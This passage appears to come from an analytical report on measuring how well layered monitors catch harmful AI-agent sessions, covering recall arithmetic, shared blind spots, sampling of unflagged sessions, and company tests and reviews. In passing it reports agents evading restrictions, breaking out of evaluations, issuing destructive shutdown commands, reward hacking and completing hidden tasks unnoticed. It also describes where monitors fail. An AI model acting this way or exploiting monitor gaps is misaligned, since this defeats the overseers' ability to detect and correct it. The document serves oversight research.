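In October 2026, OpenAI described a new internal system with four automated layers, followed by people. The bottom layer consists of activation probes, which are small classifiers that take as input a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes the usual kind of probe, a logistic regression, and compares it with the other common approach, prompting an AI model to judge the text. Probes need much less computation, since the agent's model has already computed the activations and the probe only weights and adds them.

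The probes pass on the sessions that look suspicious, along with a random 5% of the rest. In the next layer, an AI model reviews each of them, much as GPT-5.4 did in March. An agent then investigates the cases that the reviewer rates as serious enough, and a wider automated investigation can follow before people respond.

The random 5% sample can account for most of the reviewer's workload. In the earlier example of a million sessions, 100 of them harmful, probes with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2% would pass on 95 harmful sessions and 19,998 harmless ones. The random sample would add about 49,000 sessions, nearly all harmless. The reviewer would read about 69,000 sessions in total, or 7% of the traffic.

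The sample is mainly useful for estimating how much the probes miss. It catches little additional harm directly, because the probes missed five harmful sessions and a 5% sample will include, on average, only 0.25 of them.

### How the layers combine

When every layer has to flag a session before it reaches the next, and the layers make their errors independently, their rates multiply:

combined recall = recall of layer 1 × recall of layer 2

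combined false-positive rate = false-positive rate of layer 1 × false-positive rate of layer 2

Suppose the reviewer has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Excluding the random sample, the combined false-positive rate is 2% × 5%, or 0.1%, and the combined recall is 95% × 90%, or 85.5%. The next table follows the million sessions through these two layers and then through an investigating agent with the same error rates as the reviewer. All the rates are invented to show how the layers interact.

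| Stage | Recall of this layer | False-positive rate of this layer | Harmful sessions left | Harmless sessions left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | – | – | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Probes | 95% | 2% | 95 | 19,998 | 0.5% |
| Reviewer | 90% | 5% | 86 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Investigating agent | 90% | 5% | 77 | 50 | 61% |

None of these layers is precise enough to use alone. The reviewer on its own would raise about 50,000 false alarms in a million sessions. Together, the three layers leave about 127 sessions for people to read, most of them harmful. Each layer filters out at least 95% of the harmless sessions that reach it, but only 5% to 10% of the harmful ones.

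The misses still add up, since a later layer can't recover a session that an earlier one dropped. The final recall of 77% is lower than that of any single layer. This is why designers usually give the early layers a low threshold. A false alarm from a probe leads to one more automated review, while a miss probably means that nobody looks at the session.

If the reviewer also flagged 5% of the harmless sessions in the random sample, it would pass on about 3,450 false alarms instead of 1,000, and precision after the investigating agent would fall from 61% to 31%. The increase in false alarms would probably be smaller, because the probes score most sessions in the sample as harmless and the reviewer is likely to agree.

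### When layers make the same mistakes

That last point is also a reason to doubt the independence assumption. For example, an agent testing a company's security with permission may produce activations that resemble those of an attack and a log that reads like one. The reviewer would then wrongly flag far more than 5% of the harmless sessions the probes send it, even if it flags only 5% of harmless sessions overall.

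If the reviewer flagged half of the probes' false alarms, the two layers together would have a false-positive rate of 1% instead of 0.1%. They would flag about 10,000 harmless sessions, and precision after the reviewer would be 0.8% instead of 8%. If the reviewer flagged all of the probes' false alarms, the false-positive rate would be 2%, the same as with the probes alone.

In a chain like this, overlapping misses slightly improve recall, while overlapping false alarms can multiply the workload by up to 20. If the probes have 95% recall and the reviewer has 90%, their combined recall is 85.5% when their misses are independent. It rises to 90% if the reviewer also misses every harmful session that the probes miss, because the two layers then lose the same sessions instead of different ones. It falls to 85% if the layers never miss the same session.

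Shared blind spots do more damage when one layer is used to check another. The probes and the reviewer would both miss 0.5% of harmful sessions if their errors were independent, but 5% if their errors overlapped completely. With complete overlap, the random sample would include some of the sessions the probes had missed, but the reviewer would pass those as harmless, so the probes would appear to miss nothing.

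Layers are more likely to miss the same misbehaviour if they use the same evidence or similar models. If two reviewers both tended to adopt the perspective of the agent under review, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol, the second would add little. OpenAI's probes should be less prone to this problem because they use activations instead of text. An investigating agent could also help more than another reading of the same log if it gathers new evidence, for example about whether the user had authorised an action.

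The company can avoid the independence assumption by testing each layer on the sessions that reach it. If the reviewer catches 90% of the harmful sessions that the probes pass on and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, multiplying those rates by the probes' rates gives the exact combined rates, however much the two layers' errors overlap. The reviewer's false-positive rate is fairly easy to measure because nearly all the sessions that reach it are harmless. Measuring its recall requires known harmful sessions that the probes have passed on.

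The same reasoning applies to defences other than monitors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists monitoring alongside training models to behave well, isolating them in sandboxes and blocking dangerous activity. If a sandbox failed to contain 1 in 100 attempted escapes and a monitor missed 1 in 10, then 1 attempt in 1,000 would get past both, provided the failures were independent. If the company didn't run the monitor on the evaluations in which agents try to escape, 1 in 100 would get through. One evaluation in July had disabled safeguards, a flawed sandbox and no monitoring of the agents' reasoning. One of the lessons in OpenAI's technical report is that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another.

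### Tests on recorded incidents

OpenAI tested its October system on records of past incidents. The monitor could flag a case as urgent or send it for security or misalignment review. The percentages in the table are cumulative from top to bottom. The last column assumes a set of 93 incidents, which is consistent with all the percentages.

| Response counted as a catch | Share of incidents | Incidents, if there were 93 |
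|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 79.6% | 74 |
| At least security review | 90.3% | 84 |
| At least misalignment review | 91.4% | 85 |

The miss rate is therefore 20.4% if someone has to act within minutes, and 8.6% if the aim is to learn about the incident eventually. If the 93 cases are independent, the true share flagged as urgent could plausibly be from about 70% to 87%. The range would be wider if many of the records came from the same few events.

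These results are much better evidence about recall than the March alert count, because OpenAI already knew that each case was harmful. But, like METR's collection of cheating runs, the test leaves out misbehaviour that nobody noticed, which the monitor is probably worse at catching. Developers also tend to study past incidents when they improve a monitor, which would make those incidents easier to catch than new ones.

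OpenAI also compared three reviewing models, which its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduces as Sol (the flagship), Terra (a cheaper alternative) and Luna (the fastest and cheapest). The best reviewer flagged 79.6% of the incidents as urgent, the next 63.4% and the worst 20.4%. Out of 93 incidents, that would be 74, 59 and 19.

The size of the gap suggests that a company could lose most of its urgent alerts by switching reviewers. However, OpenAI cautions that prompt tuning affects the comparison. Instructions refined with one model may suit that model better than the others, so more work on the prompts could close some of the gap. The worst reviewer may also have detected many of the incidents but rated them less severe, in which case a lower threshold for urgent alerts would recover some of the loss. A higher rate also doesn't prove that a reviewer is better at telling harmful sessions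 from harmless ones, since a model that rated everything urgent would score 100%.

The headline result matches the best reviewer's 79.6%, so it appears to measure only the reviewer and not the whole chain. If the probes forwarded 95% of such incidents to the reviewer, the two layers together would flag about 76% of them as urgent.

The next table shows how strongly the number of false alerts depends on the false-positive rate. Recall on past incidents doesn't determine that number. The table assumes a recall of 79.6%, a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and about 67,000 sessions a day, which is the traffic in March if OpenAI monitored 10 million sessions in five months.

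| False-positive rate for urgent flags | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 670 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | about 67 | 7% |
| 0.01% | about 7 | 44% |

In all three rows, the monitor flags about five harmful sessions a day. A team could probably handle seven false alarms alongside them, but 670 would cause the problems seen in hospitals. The March figures suggest a rate near 0.01% is achievable for moderate alerts, although the October system may have a different threshold and OpenAI's traffic has probably grown.

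### Replaying what went wrong

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had tested a different monitor, described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), by letting an agent repeat its work. OpenAI built the monitor after a model designed to work alone for very long periods tried to get around restrictions during limited internal use. Tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour, and OpenAI suspended access to the model. The monitor judges the entire run so far, because each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something the user would not have approved. It can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

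OpenAI then rebuilt a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. These results are harder to interpret than those of a test on fixed records. The model's outputs are partly random and the rebuilt situations aren't exact copies, so the model could behave well in a replay because of the safeguards or by chance.

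The severity ratings are also debatable. In one of the missed cases, the agent issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine. The command timed out and never ran. "Low severity" is reasonable if the rating describes the damage done, but less so if it describes what the agent tried to do. The command failed by luck, and the monitor could also miss a similar one that succeeds.

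OpenAI made the first version of these safeguards deliberately cautious. It has since tuned them to interrupt users less, and says this has not weakened protection. Raising the alert threshold could achieve this only if all the interruptions it removed were false alarms. A better monitor could reduce false alarms and improve recall, but OpenAI would need to repeat the replays after tuning to confirm that recall had not fallen.

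OpenAI has also assessed how its monitoring would have handled the Hugging Face incident. It concluded that the system in use by the time of its August report would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). That would have been enough time to stop the evaluation. This is strong evidence that extending the monitor to such evaluations is worthwhile, but it comes from a single incident, and the company knew what it was looking for.

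It is also hard to keep false alarms low in cybersecurity evaluations. The agents are supposed to break into software, so almost every harmless session is a hard negative. A monitor has to distinguish an attack on the test's target, which is allowed, from an attack on the system that runs the test. If the monitor raised false alarms on 5% of runs and the company did 1,000 runs a day, the security team would have received the Hugging Face alert alongside about 50 false ones that day. Judging the July result properly would require running the same monitor, with the same threshold, on evaluations in which nothing went wrong.

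Staff would also have had to act on the alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents were using an internal software repository to communicate with one another in May and compromised it in early July, causing an outage. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs that models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. Those signs did not come from the reasoning monitor, whose alerts might have explained the danger more clearly than an outage did. OpenAI's plan after the incident includes a more centralised response process as well as wider monitoring.

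## Anthropic's risk report and the problem of counting missed cases

A company can count its monitor's false alarms by checking the flagged sessions, but the misses are in the unflagged sessions, most of which nobody opens. In the million-session example, a reviewer would find a real case in about every 112 flagged sessions, but only one of the ten misses in about every 99,000 unflagged sessions.

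If nobody does that work, recall looks better than it is. Suppose the monitor flagged 90 harmful sessions and an employee happened to notice one more, so the company knows of only 91. Measured recall is then 99%, although true recall is 90%. False alarms also annoy the people they interrupt, while a miss may go unnoticed, so a team that adjusts its threshold in response to complaints will probably set it too high.

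### What Anthropic reports about its monitoring

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives a "low" rating to the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic bases this rating partly on the models' limited ability to act covertly, and partly on monitoring and other safeguards. It considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive.

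*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an account on the security blog rud.is, says the monitoring covered about half of the tokens (the units of text that models process) in Anthropic's agent software, and that people reviewed about 50 agent runs a week. If harm were spread evenly across all of those tokens, even a perfect monitor would catch only about half of it. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had extended the monitoring to most other internal agent use.

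Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for the model Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) gives test results for a monitor that reads what a model does during training. About 90% of the reward hacks in the test triggered the monitor often enough for Anthropic to rate them a severe issue. The misses included hacks in which the model did only the part of a task that would be graded, and one in which it stated a wrong answer so confidently that an AI grader accepted it. In an adversarial version of the test, about 40% of the hacks fell below the severe level, although Anthropic considers that version unrealistic.

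The 90% is a share of the hacks tested, not of the episodes in which a model uses them. A model may repeat the same hack thousands of times in training. If the monitor flagged only 10% of 1,000 such episodes, staff would still see 100 flags. But if an agent leaked data only once, a monitor with 10% recall would have only a 10% chance of catching it. In a revised version of the update, Anthropic clarifies that the test covered one key component of its monitoring, not the full system.

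Even an accurate monitor misses cases when it is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled a set of safety classifiers for roughly 50,000 contractors. Anthropic did not notice for eleven months. The setting also stopped the system from recording flags, so this traffic would have looked the same as safe traffic in the alert counts.

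Anthropic also missed a case when it searched for evaluations in which its models had broken into real systems. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked in a letter whether the company could affirm that these were the only ones. The company had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and the agents had overlooked a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed this set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and it contained a fourth incident.

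Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four again is weak evidence of high recall, because a search with a recall of only 47% would still find all four about 5% of the time. The four incidents were also probably alike, since all of them happened in evaluations that the same outside partner had built.

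The number of misses also depends on what counts as a case. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further incidents, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic considers these much less severe than the four break-ins, so they don't contradict its September result. But a company that wanted to find every unauthorised action would count them.

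### METR's review

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they judged the company's monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested.

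The risk can be low even if the monitoring is weak. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of attempting something catastrophic, and the attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding if nothing stops it. The overall risk is 0.001% if the safeguards miss 10% of attempts and 0.009% if they miss 90%, so it is tiny either way. If a more capable model's attempt had a 50% chance of succeeding, the same miss rates would give risks of 0.5% and 4.5%. The argument that risk is low because capabilities are limited therefore has to be made again for each new model, and the monitor's miss rate matters more as that argument weakens.

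The review is limited evidence about the monitor. Jurkovic and colleagues call the review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test the monitoring themselves. Outsiders also can't judge the withheld examples.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it, and did neither. Its feedback led METR to make minor changes, mostly to wording, but none to the conclusions. A veto right makes favourable reviews less informative, because the company could have blocked unfavourable ones. This matters less here, because Anthropic allowed a critical review to be published.

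### Checking a random sample of unflagged sessions

The most direct way to estimate misses is to check a random sample of unflagged sessions, as OpenAI does with 5% of the sessions its probes don't flag. Each miss found in a 5% sample represents about 20 among all unflagged sessions. If the checkers find four, the estimate is 80 misses, but with so few found, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 200.

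A sample with no misses still leaves room for some. If a share p of unflagged sessions are harmful, the chance that n randomly chosen sessions include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If 20,000 sampled sessions contain no misses, the limit is 3/20,000, or 0.015%. In 10 million unflagged sessions, that still allows 1,500 misses.

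At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a clean sample of 20,000 can't rule out that the monitor catches nothing. Ten million sessions would contain about 1,000 harmful ones, so a monitor that missed them all would still be within the limit of 1,500 misses.

The next table shows how the limit changes with sample size. The last column assumes that the monitor has caught 900 confirmed harmful sessions. The first row uses the sample a team could check in a year at 50 sessions a week, if it picked them all at random from the unflagged sessions.

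| Sessions checked, none harmful | Upper limit on harmful share | Misses allowed in 10 million | Lowest recall allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,600 | 0.12% | about 11,500 | 7% |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 1,500 | 38% |
| 500,000 | 0.0006% | 60 | 94% |

Random sampling is impractical for extremely rare events. The first stage of Anthropic's wider search set aside about 472 million transcripts that showed no sign of internet access. To be 95% confident that these contained fewer than ten serious incidents, the company would have to check about 122 million of them at random, more than a quarter, and find no serious incidents.

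The sample also has to come from a complete list of sessions. A sample drawn from the monitor's own logs leaves out every session the monitor never read, so it could not have revealed the contractor traffic or the overlooked evaluations.

### When the checker also overlooks cases

The calculations so far assume that the checker recognises every harmful session in the sample. If the checker recognises only a fraction r of them, the limit becomes 3/(n × r). A checker who missed 30% of harmful sessions, as the radiologists did with planted cancers, would raise the limit in the 20,000-session example from 1,500 misses to about 2,100. Reviewers of unflagged sessions might do worse than the radiologists, because harmful sessions would be much rarer than the cancers were.

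The limit depends on the checker's recall on the cases the monitor missed, which are probably harder than average. A checker that catches 90% of all harmful sessions might catch only 20% of those the monitor missed, particularly if the checker and monitor are similar AI models. The limit would then be 7,500. AI checkers can also overlook evidence in a case already known to be serious. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol agents repeatedly omitted evidence and were overconfident while helping to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

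A checker's false alarms cause the opposite error. Suppose 10 million unflagged sessions contain 100 misses and an AI model checks 5% of them. The sample would include about five real misses, but with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the model would also report about 500 harmless sessions. Multiplying the total number of reports by 20 would give an estimate of about 10,000 misses, a hundred times too many. People therefore need to confirm the reported misses before anyone uses them to estimate the total.

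A second checker helps estimate how many cases the first one overlooked. If the first finds ten missed cases in the sample, the second finds eight, and four are the same, the second has found 40% of the first one's cases. Assuming it finds 40% of all missed cases, the sample contains about 8/0.4, or 20, of which the two together found 14. This estimate requires the checkers' errors to be independent. If both find the easy cases and overlook the hard ones, their findings overlap too much and the estimate is too low.

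### Looking just below the threshold

Checkers can find more misses for the same effort by concentrating on sessions that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the 10 million unflagged sessions contain 100 misses, and 80 of those are among the 100,000 sessions with the highest scores. A random sample of 20,000 of all the unflagged sessions would find 0.2 misses on average. If the checkers instead sampled 10,000 of the top 100,000, they would find about eight. Each of those would represent ten misses in the top group, because the checkers sampled a tenth of it.

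The company can also use these finds to estimate the effect of lowering the threshold. Flagging all 100,000 sessions would catch 80 more harmful ones and add 99,920 false alarms, or about 1,250 for each extra catch. The company can then weigh the cost of reviewing those false alarms against the harm of missing a case.

However, checking only sessions near the threshold can't show how often the monitor gives misbehaviour a very low score. If the checkers spent the other half of their effort on the remaining 9.9 million sessions and found nothing, those sessions could still contain up to 2,970 misses. A company that checked only the 100,000 top-scoring sessions might therefore wrongly conclude that it had found nearly all the misses. A sensible plan is to check a larger share of the high-scoring sessions than of the rest, and to weight each miss found by the number of sessions it represents.

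### Testing on constructed cases

The alternative is to construct harmful sessions and count how many the monitor catches. This takes much less work, because the testers already know the sessions are harmful and can make as many as they like. If the monitor misses 100 of 1,000 sessions, the statistical uncertainty in the miss rate is only about two percentage points either way.

But the test cases may not resemble real misbehaviour. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that one monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23%, depending on how the researchers produced the test cases. Out of 1,000 harmful sessions, the monitor would miss two at the lower rate and 230 at the higher. Adding more test cases of the same kind would not show which figure was closer to the real miss rate.

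Testers also have to choose in advance which harms to test for, and a real agent may do something nobody thought to test. Griffin and colleagues conclude that a company needs to argue separately that its constructed cases are informative about real use, and that how to do this convincingly is still an open problem.

The error could go in either direction. Very difficult test cases could make a monitor look worse than it will be in practice. But in some of the tests in its April update, Anthropic used instructions that mentioned a secret task, which the company acknowledges may make the model more likely to mention the task. The constructed cases would then be easier to catch than real ones, where the agent has no such instructions.

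Results can also go out of date as models change. On one of these tests, Mythos Preview completed its secret task unnoticed in about 3.8% of long-reasoning runs, up from almost zero for earlier models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

A monitor that misses blatant misbehaviour in constructed test cases will probably miss it in real use too, but a high score shows only that it can catch the kinds of case in the test. A company can also mix constructed cases into the random sample its checkers review, as researchers did with the mammograms, to find out how many of them the checkers overlook.

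### Why gambling researchers can count misses

Gambling researchers don't need to construct cases, because their surveys reach players whom no model has flagged. This let the French study of skill-based games count 27 missed problem gamblers out of 110. The survey was an outside check because the model played no part in choosing who took it and the answers contained information that the account records did not.

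It also helped that problem gambling was fairly common. The French researchers needed only 1,472 held-out players to get 110 problem gamblers. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, they would have needed about 1.1 million players.

AI companies sometimes get outside evidence from the people an agent harms, as when Hugging Face reported the July attack. Such reports can show that a monitor missed something, but not how much it misses.

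A company could come closer to the gambling survey by asking employees about a random sample of their own sessions, whether or not the monitor had flagged them. Employees would often know whether the agent had permission to delete a file, even if the log doesn't record it. They would be less useful for finding hidden sabotage, since they may not know about it. The company would also need a very large number of answers to measure recall for anything as rare as 1 in 10,000.
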